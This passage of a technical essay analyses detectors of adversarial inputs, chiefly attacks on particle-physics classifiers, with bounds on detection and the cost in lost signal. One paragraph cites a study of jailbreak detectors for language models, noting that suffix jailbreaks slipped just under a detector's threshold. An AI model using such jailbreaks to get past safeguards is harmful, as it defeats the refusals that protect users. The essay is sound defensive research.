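Metzen and colleagues tested how the choice of layer affects detection. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was a 32-layer ResNet, a type of network whose blocks each add a correction to their input instead of replacing it. It had an initial layer, three groups of five blocks, a step that averages over the image, and an output layer. The resolution started at 32 × 32 and halved at the start of the second group and again at the third. The classifier labelled 91.3% of clean test images correctly.

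Metzen and colleagues attached a small convolutional network to the classifier at different depths and trained it for 20 passes through the data. It detected the fast gradient sign method and its iterative versions best when attached after the first group of blocks. They note that the classifier has extracted fairly abstract features by that point but still has the full spatial resolution. This is plausible because these attacks make small changes across the whole image, and later layers merge neighbouring positions.

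DeepFool was the exception, as the detector worked best on it when placed after the last group. Metzen and colleagues do not explain why. The reason may be that DeepFool stops as soon as the label changes, which leaves its images close to a boundary between classes. This may show most clearly in the last layers, from which the classifier computes its label. If so, the detector was partly recognising borderline images.

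They measured what they call detectability, the detector's accuracy on a test set with one adversarial copy of every clean image. Detectability was above 80% for every attack that pushed the classifier's accuracy below 30%, and above 90% for every attack that pushed it below 10%. The most damaging attacks were therefore relatively easy to detect, although people could not see the changes in any of the images.

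Accuracy alone does not show how many clean images a detector rejects. On a balanced test set, 90% accuracy means the share of clean images flagged and the share of adversarial images missed add up to 20%, so the detector could be flagging anywhere from 0% to 20% of clean images.

For larger images, Metzen and colleagues used ten classes of ImageNet and VGG16, a pretrained classifier. They attached the detector after the fourth of VGG16's pooling layers, which reduce the resolution. The detector's five main layers have about 2.3 million weights, under 2% of the 138 million in VGG16. Detectability was at least 85% for every attack except the iterative L2 method at its smallest setting, where the detector did no better than guessing.

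Metzen and colleagues suspect that training got stuck, because a detector trained on larger perturbations could recognise these small ones. The detector has to find a very faint pattern, and gradient-based training makes little progress if small adjustments to the weights barely lower the loss. They suggest that another attachment point, detector layout or choice of training settings might have worked.

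This matters for the physics result from Flek and colleagues, who limited perturbations to measurement error and got a detector AUC of 0.495. Their perturbations may have left no trace, or the training may have failed as it did on ImageNet. One check would be to train a detector on larger perturbations from the same attack and test it on perturbations within measurement error. Another would be to start training with large perturbations and gradually shrink them. If the detector still did no better than guessing, the claim that the perturbations are undetectable would be much stronger.

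### The physics detector and the ten-run test

Bechtle and colleagues used the raw-input design. Their Higgs detector takes the 30 features of an event and passes them through fully connected layers of 300, 102, 12, 6 and 1 nodes. The last node returns the score between 0 and 1. The classifier has the same layout, and each network has 42,163 adjustable parameters. For jet tagging, both networks take 87 features and have 59,263 parameters, but are otherwise identical to the Higgs networks in layout. Each network needs about 41,000 multiplications per Higgs event. Adding the detector doubles that, but the total is still small by the standards of modern neural networks.

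A simulation does not depend on the weights of any classifier that physicists later train on it. Bechtle and colleagues therefore tested whether a detector would recognise adversarial events made with a classifier other than the one used to train it. They ran the procedure ten times, each time training a new classifier from different random starting weights, attacking it, and training a detector on the resulting events. They then tested each detector on the adversarial test events from the other nine runs. They had first tried attacks with full access to the target classifier, but found it very hard to make a network robust against those.

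In a parallel test of adversarial training on the Higgs task, with similar attack settings, the attacks fooled undefended classifiers about 70% of the time. This average is slightly raised because it includes each run's attack on its own classifier. With the detectors in place, the corrected fooling ratio was between 0.05 and 0.08. If the ratio without detectors was also 0.7 in the detector test, the detectors caught roughly 89–93% of the events that had fooled a classifier.

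That is a large improvement, but a detector that flagged every event would reduce the corrected fooling ratio to zero, so the figure is meaningful only alongside the share of clean events that the detector lets through. Bechtle and colleagues' detectors always told clean from adversarial events significantly better than chance, but this doesn't support their conclusion that the loss of clean events is negligible. A detector can do far better than chance and still reject one clean event in five, a loss of signal that physicists would not consider negligible.

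All ten classifiers have the same architecture, so the test shows only that a detector does not depend on one particular set of classifier weights. A classifier with a different architecture might be vulnerable to different changes, which the detector might not recognise.

For the jets, Bechtle and colleagues give the corrected fooling ratios only as a plot. The attack in this test was cruder than the one that produced the 0.675 fooling ratio. Its limit on how much any single change could distort the correlations was ten times looser, and its limit for the histograms was more than three times looser. It also had to change a feature even when every candidate change exceeded the limits. Cruder changes should be easier to detect, so success in this test would not guarantee success against the finer attack.

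### Replacing the classifier

Developers regularly retrain and replace classifiers, and the detector's design determines how much of it they can keep. A detector built as an extra class in the classifier is lost when that network is replaced. A detector that reads the raw input can still run, because it never uses the classifier, but it was trained on attacks against the old one. The ten-run test suggests that it can cope with new weights in the same architecture. If the architecture changes, it is safer to attack the new classifier and retrain the detector on the resulting examples.

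Inner-layer detectors have the most trouble with a new classifier. It may have a different number of activations, and even if the number is the same, they will mean different things. Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *GraphRectify*, measured this by moving detectors between three image classifiers, ResNet18, ResNet34 and MobileNetV2. Averaged over three datasets and all their tests, a detector moved without adaptation had an AUC of 0.299, so it tended to give clean images higher scores than adversarial ones.

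GraphRectify keeps part of the old detector. The original detector reads activations at four depths of the classifier and converts each set into a list of 128 numbers. A small graph network links the four lists according to how similar they are, combines information across the links, and returns a score. When the classifier changes, the developer freezes the graph network and trains only new conversion layers, plus a correction for each depth:

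v′ = v_new + 0.1 · tanh( R(v_new, v_old) )

Here v_new is the list of activations from the new classifier, v_old is the list from the old classifier for the same image, and R is a small trainable network. Because tanh outputs lie between −1 and 1, the correction changes each number in v_new by at most 0.1. It shifts the new activations towards the patterns the graph network was trained on.

GraphRectify had an average AUC of 0.877, compared with 0.840 for a detector with the same structure trained from scratch on the new classifier. The gain was largest when the new classifier was of a different type. When the detector was transferred from ResNet18 to MobileNetV2, its AUC was 0.850, compared with 0.781 for the one trained from scratch. The attacks were hard to detect because they targeted the classifier and the detector together. The figures are therefore not comparable with those of Metzen's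 detectors against oblivious attacks.

GraphRectify's advantage over training from scratch depended on the amount of data. With 1% of the training images for the new classifier, training from scratch did better (AUC 0.789 against 0.764). GraphRectify did better on average from 5% onwards, and it beat training from scratch in 127 of 180 combinations of dataset, classifier pair, data share and attack. On STL-10, which has few labelled images, it needed 25% of the data to do better.

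The comparison may also favour GraphRectify because the detectors trained from scratch got little training. Vashagh and Razavi-Far limited each pass to 20 batches of 128 images and allowed five passes on two of the three datasets, for a total of at most 12,800 images, each with its adversarial copy. Metzen and colleagues trained their detector on 45,000 images in each of 20 passes, or 900,000 in total. A detector trained from scratch probably needs the extra training more than one that inherits a working graph network, so the gap of 0.037 might shrink with longer training.

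GraphRectify also has to run the old classifier on every image to obtain v_old, so upgrading to a faster classifier would not save computing time. Vashagh and Razavi-Far suggest training a smaller network to imitate the old one, but they have not tested this.

They report no false positive rate for clean images. The closest figure is accuracy at a threshold of 0.5, which was 70.8% for GraphRectify and 66.5% for training from scratch. If the test set was half clean and half adversarial, as the training pairs were, GraphRectify's false positive and false negative rates add up to about 58%. If the two rates were equal, it would reject about 29% of clean images.

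## The boundary it learns, and adversarial events inside the signal region

A better architecture or more training data can improve a detector only up to a limit, which depends on how much the clean and adversarial events overlap. In a search for a rare process, the overlap is worst in the signal region.

### What a cross-entropy detector approximates

Consider a small volume around a point x in feature space. The density of a group of events at x is the share of the group that falls inside the volume, divided by the size of the volume. Let a(x), s(x) and b(x) be the densities of adversarial, clean signal and clean background events, and let w_a, w_s and w_b be the shares of the three groups in the training set. Near x, adversarial and clean training events then occur in the proportions

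A = w_a · a(x) and C = w_s · s(x) + w_b · b(x)

If the detector's output at x is d, these events add −A ln d − C ln(1 − d) to the cross-entropy loss. The slope of this expression with respect to d is −A/d + C/(1 − d), which is zero when

d = A / (A + C)

The loss is lowest at this value, so an ideal detector returns the adversarial events' share of the total density, with each density weighted by its group's share of the training set. At a threshold of 0.5, it flags every point where A is larger than C.

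Suppose the densities at some point are 0.3 for adversarial events, 0.5 for signal and 0.02 for background. The output depends on the training mix:

| Training mix (adversarial / signal / background) | A | C | Output | Flagged at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 / 0.25 / 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.54 | Yes |
| 0.01 / 0.495 / 0.495 | 0.003 | 0.257 | 0.01 | No |

Signal has the highest density of the three groups at this point, but the detector in the first row still flags it because its training set contains twice as many adversarial events as signal events. If the clean half of the training set had a realistic mix, with one signal event for every 400 background events, the result would be worse for the signal, with C falling to 0.011 and the output rising to 0.93.

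A developer can correct the output for a different share of adversarial events without retraining. The odds d/(1 − d) are 1.15 in the first row. Going from equal numbers of clean and adversarial events to one adversarial event in 100 divides the odds by 99, which gives the output in the second row. In physics nobody knows the right share to use, because a simulation error may affect every event or none. The output is therefore more useful for ranking events than as a probability, and the threshold has to be chosen another way.

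Cranmer, Pavez and Louppe derived the formula for a squared-error loss in *Approximating Likelihood Ratios with Calibrated Discriminative Classifiers* (2015) and noted that cross-entropy ranks events in the same way. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026) proves the formula directly for cross-entropy. Physicists use the result, sometimes called the "likelihood ratio trick", to estimate ratios of densities that they can simulate but cannot write down.

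A real network only approximates the ideal output. The approximation is best where there are many training events. Where there are none of either kind, the formula gives 0/0, and the output depends on how the network extrapolates.

### The limit for any detector

Let c(x) be the density of all clean events. The Neyman–Pearson lemma implies that, among rules that flag the same share of clean events, the one that catches the most adversarial events flags the points where a(x)/c(x) is highest. Any other rule leaves out some points with a high ratio and flags some with a lower ratio. Swapping the two, in amounts that contain equal numbers of clean events, catches more adversarial events without flagging more clean ones. The ideal detector's output rises with this ratio, so thresholding it catches the most adversarial events possible at every false positive rate.

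How good that trade-off is depends on the total variation distance between the two distributions:

T = ½ ∫ |a(x) − c(x)| dx

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they do not overlap at all. The detection rate is the integral of a over the flagged region, and the false positive rate is the integral of c over the same region. Their difference is the integral of a − c, which is largest when the detector flags every point where a exceeds c and no others. That largest value is T, so for every detector

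detection rate − false positive rate ≤ T

If T is 0.3, for example, a detector that catches 90% of adversarial events must also flag at least 60% of clean ones. If T is 0, the detector flags the same fraction of adversarial and clean events at every threshold, so it does no better than flagging events at random.

The same limit applies to the AUC. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the false positive rate, and it cannot rise above the line T + false positive rate or above 1. This rules out a triangle in the top left corner with two sides of length 1 − T, so

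AUC ≤ 1 − ½(1 − T)² = ½ + T − T²/2

*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) used this bound to argue that detecting machine-written text becomes harder as language models improve. By the formula, an AUC above 0.9 requires a T of at least 0.55.

An attacker can also choose among many perturbations. *Can Pixels Alone Reveal Image Origin?* (Yao, 2026) analyses this case for networks that judge where an image came from. The best separation any such network can guarantee equals the distance between the distribution of genuine images and the closest one the attacker can produce by editing. If the attacker can reproduce the genuine distribution exactly, every network fails. In principle, CONSERVAttack is far from reproducing it, because it preserves only the distribution of each feature and the correlations between pairs of features.

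These limits apply to judging one event at a time, but a whole sample can be recognisably different even when no single event is. *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (Garland, 2026) cites earlier work showing that the number of independent samples needed for reliable detection grows as 1/T². With a T of 0.01, that is roughly 10,000 events, which is not many for a collider experiment. Some image defences described in *One Stone, Two Birds* (2025) already measure the discrepancy between clean and adversarial distributions instead of training a detector for one classifier. Such a test could suit simulation errors, which affect whole samples, but it would not identify which events to drop.

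### The donut experiment

Nobody can look at a detector's boundary in 30 or 87 dimensions, so Bechtle and colleagues built a toy problem with two features. Signal events follow a round Gaussian centred on the origin, and background events form a ring around it. The background events' angles are spread evenly, and their distances from the origin vary around a fixed radius with the same standard deviation as the signal features. The two classes overlap slightly, and the two features are linearly uncorrelated within each class.

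The researchers trained a classifier to separate signal from background and used CONSERVAttack to perturb only the background events. They allowed the attack ten rounds and 150 candidate values per feature. A single change could distort the correlations by at most 0.05, compared with a limit of 0.0002 in the main Higgs attack.

In a histogram of either feature, the clean background has two peaks with a dip between them, because the ring has a hole. After the attack, the peaks were smaller but the dip remained. The attack was much more obvious in a plot of both features together, where a large share of the background had moved from the ring into the hole, on top of the signal. Many of the events that moved came from near the horizontal and vertical axes. This is probably because an event near either axis already has one coordinate close to zero, so changing the other is enough to bring it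 to the centre, while an event on the diagonal needs both changed.

The attack had a fooling ratio of 0.354, and the adversarial events that fooled the classifier lay almost entirely in the central signal region. Bechtle and colleagues then trained a detector to separate adversarial background from clean events of both classes. Its detection rate of 0.568 lowered the fooling ratio to 0.153. It also flagged 21.2% of clean events, for a clean efficiency of 0.788.

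The detection rate exceeds the false positive rate by 0.356, so T between clean events and successful adversarial events must be at least that large, apart from chance fluctuations in the test set. Another detector might achieve a larger difference, but the overlap in the centre limits how much larger. Bechtle and colleagues point out that many adversarial events lie well inside the signal region, where a detector could catch them only by also flagging a significant fraction of clean signal.

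The 0.788 figure is an average over clean signal and clean background, and the efficiency for signal alone is almost certainly lower. Successful adversarial events are common in the centre, where the signal is, and rare on the ring, where most of the clean background is. Most false alarms from a detector that follows the density ratio will therefore be signal events. Bechtle and colleagues do not report the two classes separately. If the test set held equal numbers of each and the detector passed all the clean background, its clean-signal efficiency would be 0.576. If it passed the same fraction of both classes, the efficiency would be 0.788. The true value probably lies between the two.

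Garland derived a general version of this argument to explain why software for detecting AI-written essays wrongly accuses some groups of students more than others. For any subgroup of clean inputs,

share of the subgroup flagged ≥ detection rate − T(subgroup)

where T(subgroup) is the distance between that subgroup alone and the inputs the detector is meant to catch. The closer the subgroup is to those inputs, the more of it a useful detector must flag. In the essay case, the subgroup might be students writing in a second language. In the donut, it is the signal.

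### How much signal a veto removes

A simplified version of the donut allows exact calculation. Let each signal feature have a standard deviation of 1, and let the classifier accept every event within a distance of 2 from the origin. The share of signal within a radius r is

1 − exp(−r²/2)

so the classifier's signal efficiency is 0.865. Now suppose the successful adversarial events are spread evenly over the accepted disc. Their density is 0.080 everywhere in the disc, while the signal density falls from 0.159 at the centre to 0.022 at the edge. The two are equal at a radius of 1.18. Signal is more common inside this radius, and adversarial events are more common outside it. The best detector is therefore a veto on events beyond some radius:

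| Detector flags radii above | Signal left | Accepted signal lost | Adversarial events caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.865 | 0% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.675 | 22% | 44% |
| 1.18 | 0.500 | 42% | 65% |
| 1 | 0.393 | 55% | 75% |

The classifier already rejects everything beyond a radius of 2, so flags matter only inside that disc. To match the donut experiment's detection rate of 0.568, the veto would have to start at a radius of 1.31, which would remove a third of the accepted signal.

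T between the signal and these adversarial events is 0.29. By Garland's inequality, any detector that catches 75% of them must flag at least 46% of all signal events. The veto at radius 1 flags 47%, so a more sophisticated network could barely improve on it.

The boundary here also depends on the training mix. If the training set had only 0.354 successful adversarial events per signal event, a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag only events at radii above 1.86 and catch 13% of the adversarial events.

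This result depends on the assumption that the attack spreads its events evenly over the disc. If the attack left them near the edge, the detector could catch most of them while rejecting little clean signal. If it distributed them exactly like the accepted signal, every veto would remove the same share of signal and adversarial events.

### Why more features help the detector

The detectors that Bechtle and colleagues trained on the 30-feature Higgs data caught roughly 90% of the events that had fooled a classifier, compared with 57% in the donut. They attribute the weak donut result to the data having only two features, which leaves the detector little space to separate the groups.

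One reason more features could help is that small shifts add up. Suppose an attack shifts every feature by a tenth of its standard deviation, always in the same direction, and that the features are independent and Gaussian. The distance between the centres of the clean and shifted distributions, in standard deviations, is 0.1 times the square root of the number of features. The best possible detector then improves as follows:

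| Features | Distance between centres | T | Best possible AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.54 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.65 |
| 87 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 3.16 | 0.89 | 0.99 |

This is the same effect that lets an attacker flip a classifier by nudging many features at once. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (2020) shows that the amount of Gaussian noise needed to hide a fixed shift in every feature grows with the square root of the number of features.

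CONSERVAttack does not shift all events in the same direction, since that would distort the histograms. The more important reason in its case is probably that a classifier's signal region is much larger than the part that signal events occupy. In the donut, the two nearly coincide, so an adversarial event that reaches the signal region lands among signal events. With 30 features, an event can cross the classifier's boundary and land where neither signal nor background normally occurs. The attack has no term that pulls events towards real signal events. It constrains the 30 histograms and 435 pairwise correlations, but not the joint patterns of the 4,060 groups of three features.

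Bechtle and colleagues similarly conclude that their detectors use more complex relationships among the features, because the detectors recognised events that passed the usual statistical comparisons. The comparison with the donut is only suggestive, though, because the attack settings and the classes attacked also differed.

Some clean events also lie where adversarial events are common. To check for this on the jets, Bechtle and colleagues counted how many of ten detectors flagged each clean event. If the errors were independent and equally likely for every event, the counts would follow a binomial distribution. Significantly more events than expected were flagged two, three or four times, which they take as evidence that some clean events systematically look adversarial. The excess could also arise because events differ in how close they are to the boundary, which alone would produce more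 repeated flags than the binomial model predicts. Because the excess was at two to four flags rather than nine or ten, it also suggests that the boundaries of the detectors, each trained on attacks on a different classifier, agree only in part.

Overlap can also come from the way a detector summarises its input. Joe, Hamm and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Separate Clusters of Adversarial Representations for Robust Adversarial Detection*, trained a network to place handwritten digits in ten clusters, one per class, and then attacked it. The adversarial digits formed their own clusters, which overlapped the clean clusters of the classes they imitated. The same happened with an ordinary classifier and three existing detectors. This is a limitation of the last layer's output, which contains only part of the information in the image, although Joe and colleagues call it a fundamental limitation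 of earlier detectors. Summarising the input can reduce T but never increase it. When they trained a network to give adversarial digits a separate cluster, the overlap largely disappeared. That remedy can't help in the donut, because the detector already has both features and there is no more information to recover.

### A test with realistic perturbations

The 2026 study by Flek and colleagues is a useful test of whether more features always help the detector. If they did, the detector should do well on any attack against a network with many inputs, but the one in this study did no better than guessing.

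Besides the 2% uncertainty in momenta, they assumed 0.1% for angles and 0.5% for the distances that describe how closely a track passes the collision point. Electric charge stayed fixed. Within three times these uncertainties, the attack took 20 small gradient steps to maximise

classification loss − 0.5 · χ² − 0.5 · (average of z²)

Here χ² measures the change in each feature's histogram, and z is a feature's shift divided by its uncertainty. The last term penalises large shifts, and the attack also took smaller steps as z grew, so that the shifts would resemble ordinary measurement errors.

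Flek and colleagues simulated 100,000 events, each with 12 features, for the task of separating top-quark pairs from W-boson pairs. The classifier was a small network with about 7,000 weights, and the detector had the same layout. The detector's AUC for telling unperturbed top-quark events, the signal, from perturbed ones was 0.495 ± 0.002.

The other two tasks used far more inputs. A graph network that distinguished quark jets from gluon jets received up to 50 tracks with six features each, or 300 numbers per jet. A transformer with about 400,000 weights, which can relate every track to every other, took all the charged tracks in an event and estimated whether a large amount of momentum was missing. The detectors for these tasks also had an AUC close to 0.5, so the number of features alone cannot explain why detectors work against CONSERVAttack.

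The size and direction of the shifts are a better explanation. Suppose jet momentum averages 100 GeV, with a standard deviation of 50 GeV across events. A random 2% error changes the momentum by about 2 GeV, which raises the standard deviation from 50 to 50.04 GeV, and a detector would have to notice that increase of less than 0.1%. Combining many features does not help much when each contributes so little and the shifts have no common direction. CONSERVAttack does not limit the change to a single event, so it can move events into regions where clean events rarely occur.

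| | CONSERVAttack on the Higgs data | Flek and colleagues, top-quark task |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on each event | None | Three times the measurement uncertainty |
| Limit on the sample | Histograms and pairwise correlations | Histograms, plus a penalty on large shifts |
| Features | 30 | 12 |
| Fooling ratio | 0.89 | 0.02–0.03 |
| Detector's training events | Successful adversarial events and clean events | Perturbed and unperturbed signal events |
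| Detector's result | Catches roughly 90% of fooling events | AUC of 0.495 |

The training events matter for the comparison, because only a few per cent of the perturbed signal events that Flek and colleagues used had changed label. A detector that recognised all of these events and guessed on the rest would have an AUC of only about 0.51. The measured AUC is lower than that, but a weaker ability to recognise these events would be hard to see in this test.

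The study's design also favours an AUC near 0.5. In the procedure that Flek and colleagues recommend, the perturbed sample must pass this check before physicists use it to estimate an uncertainty, so a perturbation that a network could easily detect would fail. Their result is therefore good evidence that damaging perturbations can be nearly undetectable, but it gives little information about how often real simulation errors are this hard to detect.

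The perturbed events are nearly undetectable, but they are not distributed identically to the unperturbed ones, since the classifier's AUC fell from 0.842 on unperturbed events to 0.815 on perturbed ones. This AUC compares random pairs of signal and background events, so replacing the signal events with perturbed ones can change it by at most T for the signal, and the same holds for the background. The two distances must therefore add up to at least 0.027, apart from statistical error, and at least one of them must be 0.0135 or more. For that class, an ideal detector would have an AUC of at least 0.507, and the classifier's own score, with a suitable threshold, would already separate perturbed from unperturbed events slightly better than chance.

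When Flek and colleagues trained the classifier only on perturbed events, its AUC on unperturbed events was 0.824, compared with 0.842 after normal training. The two AUCs should have been the same if the perturbed events had exactly the same distribution as the originals, so this result also suggests that the distributions differ.

These differences are too small to make a detector useful. If T is 0.0135, catching half of the adversarial events would mean flagging at least 48.65% of the clean ones. But 0.0135 is only a lower limit on the true distance. Garland notes that a classifier stuck at 50% accuracy doesn't prove that two distributions are the same.

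Flek and colleagues also describe the detectors' AUC as consistent with guessing "when combining classes". Pooling signal and background can hide a change, because the two classes shift in opposite directions and the shifts partly cancel. For the top-quark task, they report the AUC for the signal but not for the W-boson background. Training a separate detector for each class in all three tasks would be a stricter test.

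## Setting the threshold and pricing the lost signal

After training a detector, the developer chooses its threshold, which determines how many adversarial events get through and how much clean signal the experiment loses. In a search for a rare process, physicists can express the lost signal as lost data and work out how many adversarial events there must be for the detector to be worth running.

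### Why one AUC can hide the cost

Choosing a threshold means choosing one point on the ROC curve. The AUC is the average detection rate over every false positive rate from 0 to 1, so most of it comes from false positive rates too high for any experiment.

Two hypothetical detectors both have an AUC of 0.9. Detector A gives 80% of adversarial events a higher score than any clean event, but can't tell the other 20% from clean events at all. Detector B gives every adversarial event a high score, but gives 20% of clean events equally high scores.

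| Clean events flagged | Detector A catches | Detector B catches |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 80% | 5% |
| 5% | 81% | 25% |
| 20% | 84% | 100% |

A search that can lose 1% of its signal needs detector A, while a system that must catch every adversarial input and can send a fifth of its clean inputs for human review needs detector B.

Real detectors can differ this much too. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors for jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to answer requests it should refuse. On the model Llama-2, one detector had an AUC of 0.942 for a family of jailbreaks that add a suffix to the request. At a threshold meant to flag 5% of ordinary prompts, it caught only 11.4% of these jailbreaks. Their scores were bunched just below that threshold, so lowering it slightly caught them all and raised the false positive rate only from 5.4% to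 7.6%. The AUC doesn't show the failure or how few extra false positives it would have taken to fix it.

Accuracy has the same weakness, since many combinations of missed attacks and false alarms can give the same figure. Carlini and Wagner therefore ask researchers to report at least the detection rate at a 1% false positive rate, and preferably the whole ROC curve.

### The cost of catching nearly everything

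Some developers choose a threshold that lets almost no attack through. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents detectors for uses where a missed attack does more harm than a false alarm. They use a rule based on how far the classifier's top class leads the runner-up, rather than a trained network. A small perturbation can push an input only a little way past the boundary between classes, so the rule flags inputs with a small lead. It also flags clean inputs near a boundary, and must flag more of them to guard against larger attacks.

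The table gives results for one version of the rule. The perturbation size is the L2 distance.

| Classifier and images | Perturbation size | Adversarial images caught | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.05 | 100% | 15.6% |
| VGG16, CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 100% | 93.6% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.1 | 99.7% | 9.4% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.8% | 53.5% |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 0.1 | 100% | 3.6% |
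| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 1.0 | 99.3% | 26.6% |

The detection rate barely changes, while the share of clean images lost ranges from 3.6% to 93.6%. That loss depends on the classifier as well as the attack. Adversarial training of the CIFAR-10 classifier moves clean images further from the decision boundaries, and it reduced the share of clean images the rule flagged at a perturbation size of 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%.

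The last few percentage points of detection can add the most false alarms. On ViT-B/16 at a perturbation size of 1.0, an earlier detector called A²D caught 93.1% of adversarial images and flagged 11.2% of clean ones. The rule of Zhang and colleagues caught about six percentage points more of the adversarial images but flagged about 15 points more of the clean ones.

### Setting the threshold on clean events

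Developers rarely know what attacks or errors a detector will meet, so they usually set the threshold using only clean inputs. In the standard method, described in *Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026), the developer scores clean inputs held out from training and sets the threshold so that only a chosen share of them, such as 2%, score above it. *Feature Squeezing* (2017) used the same method with a limit of 5%. It rejected the common alternative of maximising accuracy on the training set because most real inputs are clean, so a detector with high accuracy could still raise too many false alarms to be useful.

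In a physics search, the clean inputs that matter most are signal events that the classifier accepts. Background events would dominate a realistic sample, so a threshold that flags 2% of it could flag a much larger share of the signal. A physicist who wants to lose at most 5% of the accepted signal should therefore take the simulated signal events that pass the classifier and set the threshold at the score that 5% of them exceed. The true loss will typically be within about 0.7 percentage points of the target with 1,000 such events, and within about 1.5 points with 200.

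This method works only if future clean inputs resemble the ones used to set the threshold. Tehabsim and colleagues used 200 prompts from a curated collection of instructions to set thresholds at which detectors would flag 5% of clean prompts. On prompts from real users, their main detector flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the language model. Thresholds set on equally few real-user prompts did better, so the small sample was not the cause. Physicists face a similar risk when they set a threshold on simulated events and apply it to recorded ones, because the simulation errors that the detector is meant to catch could also make the threshold wrong.

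### How many flags are real

When attacks are rare, most flags are false alarms even if the detector is fairly good. Take the rates that Carlini and Wagner measured for one detector against a strong attack, 81% detection with 28% false positives, and suppose that one input in 1,000 is adversarial. Out of 100,000 inputs, the detector will flag:

- 81 of the 100 adversarial inputs
- 27,972 of the 99,900 clean inputs

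Only 81 of the 28,053 flags, or about 0.3%, are real attacks. Cutting the false positive rate to 1% would raise that share to 7.5%. For half of the flags to be real, the false positive rate would have to be about 0.08%, or one clean input in 1,200.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument about software that watches computer networks for break-ins, and concluded that the false alarm rate limits its performance. According to *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022), the field is still unclear about what counts as a low false alarm rate.

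The right threshold depends partly on who reviews the flags. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) tests a detector for malicious software packages, tuned to a false positive rate of 0.1% for PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, and 10% for a company. At 10,000 packages a day, those rates would produce 10 and 1,000 false alarms a day. A company that checks 50 packages a day would get five at the higher rate.

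Physicists drop flagged events without reviewing them, so the share of flagged events that are adversarial matters less to them. They need to know how much sensitivity the search loses by dropping clean events and how much it gains by dropping adversarial ones.

### What lost signal costs a search

An event counts towards a discovery only if it passes both networks. The total signal efficiency is therefore

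total signal efficiency = (share of signal the classifier accepts) × (share of that accepted signal the detector lets through)

The second factor covers only accepted signal events, so it can differ from the detector's efficiency on all signal. Suppose the classifier accepts 500 of 1,000 signal events, and the detector flags 120 of the 1,000. If 100 of those 120 are among the accepted events, the detector's efficiency on accepted signal is 0.8 and the total efficiency is 0.4. Using the efficiency on all signal, 0.88, would give 0.44, which is too high. This error is likely when the adversarial events in training were background pushed into the signal region, because the detector then flags the most signal in that region.

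The sensitivity of the search is roughly S/√B, counting only events in the signal region. If the detector lets through a share ε_s of the accepted signal and a share ε_b of the accepted background, it multiplies the sensitivity by

ε_s / √ε_b

S and B both grow in proportion to the amount of data, so S/√B grows with the square root of that amount. Squaring the factor by which the detector multiplies S/√B gives the share of the data that would produce the same sensitivity without a detector.

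| Detector rejects | Sensitivity multiplied by | Same as keeping this share of the data |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of signal, 20% of background | 0.894 | 80% |
| 20% of signal, 10% of background | 0.843 | 71% |
| 20% of signal, no background | 0.800 | 64% |

Losing 20% of both signal and background is as bad as losing 20% of the data, so the experiment would have to record 25% more collisions to make up for it. If the detector rejects signal more often than background, as it probably did in the donut experiment, the loss is worse.

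S/√B is an approximation. Canonero and Cowan (2026), in *Discovery Sensitivity for a Counting Experiment with Background Uncertainty*, derive it by treating the event count as Gaussian and show that it holds when S is much smaller than B. Otherwise they recommend

√( 2 [ (S + B) ln(1 + S/B) − S ] )

For 50 signal events and 400 background events, this formula gives 2.45 and S/√B gives 2.5, so the simple version is good enough. With very little background it fails badly. Punzi, in *Sensitivity of searches for new signals and its optimization*, gives the example of a search that expects 0.1 signal events and 0.00001 background events. Its S/√B is about 32, compared with 10 for a search that expects ten signal events and one background event, although the first search will almost certainly see nothing. Punzi proposes choosing the selection that maximises

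ε / (a/2 + √B)

where ε is the signal efficiency and a is the number of standard deviations required for a discovery, usually 5. The a/2 term stops the measure from rewarding ever smaller backgrounds.

### How many adversarial events make a detector worthwhile

Suppose A adversarial events reach the signal region along with S signal events and B clean background events. Without a detector, the sensitivity is S/√(B + A). A detector that catches a share d of the adversarial events changes it to

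ε_s S / √( ε_b B + (1 − d) A )

Setting the two equal and solving for A gives the break-even point. The detector improves the search only if

A > B · (ε_b − ε_s²) / (ε_s² + d − 1)

With a signal efficiency of 0.8, a background efficiency of 0.9 and a detection rate of 0.9, the fraction is 0.26/0.54, or 0.48. With 100 clean background events, the detector is therefore worth using only if more than about 48 adversarial events reach the signal region. This number does not depend on the size of the signal.

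In the search with 40,000 background events, of which the classifier accepts 400, the break-even point is about 193 adversarial events, or just under 0.5% of the whole background. A simulation error that moved one background event in 200 into the signal region would justify the detector, provided the detector recognised those events as well as it does those from the attack.

A detector can be useful only if the formula's denominator is positive, which means ε_s² must exceed the share of adversarial events that the detector misses. A detector that only guesses can't meet this condition at any threshold. The donut detector missed 43% of adversarial events, so it would need a signal efficiency above 0.66 to be useful.

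Punzi's measure is less favourable to the detector because removing background improves the score less. For a discovery at five standard deviations, the break-even point in the first example rises from 48 adversarial events to about 67. With one clean background event instead of 100, the break-even point rises from about 0.5 to about 3.

The best threshold also depends on A. The next table compares four thresholds for one invented detector, again with 100 clean background events. The last three columns give the sensitivity relative to using no detector.

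| ε_s | ε_b | d | Break-even A | A = 0 | A = 20 | A = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.4 | 8 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.10 |
| 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.6 | 15 | 0.96 | 1.01 | 1.14 |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.8 | 23 | 0.92 | 0.99 | 1.19 |
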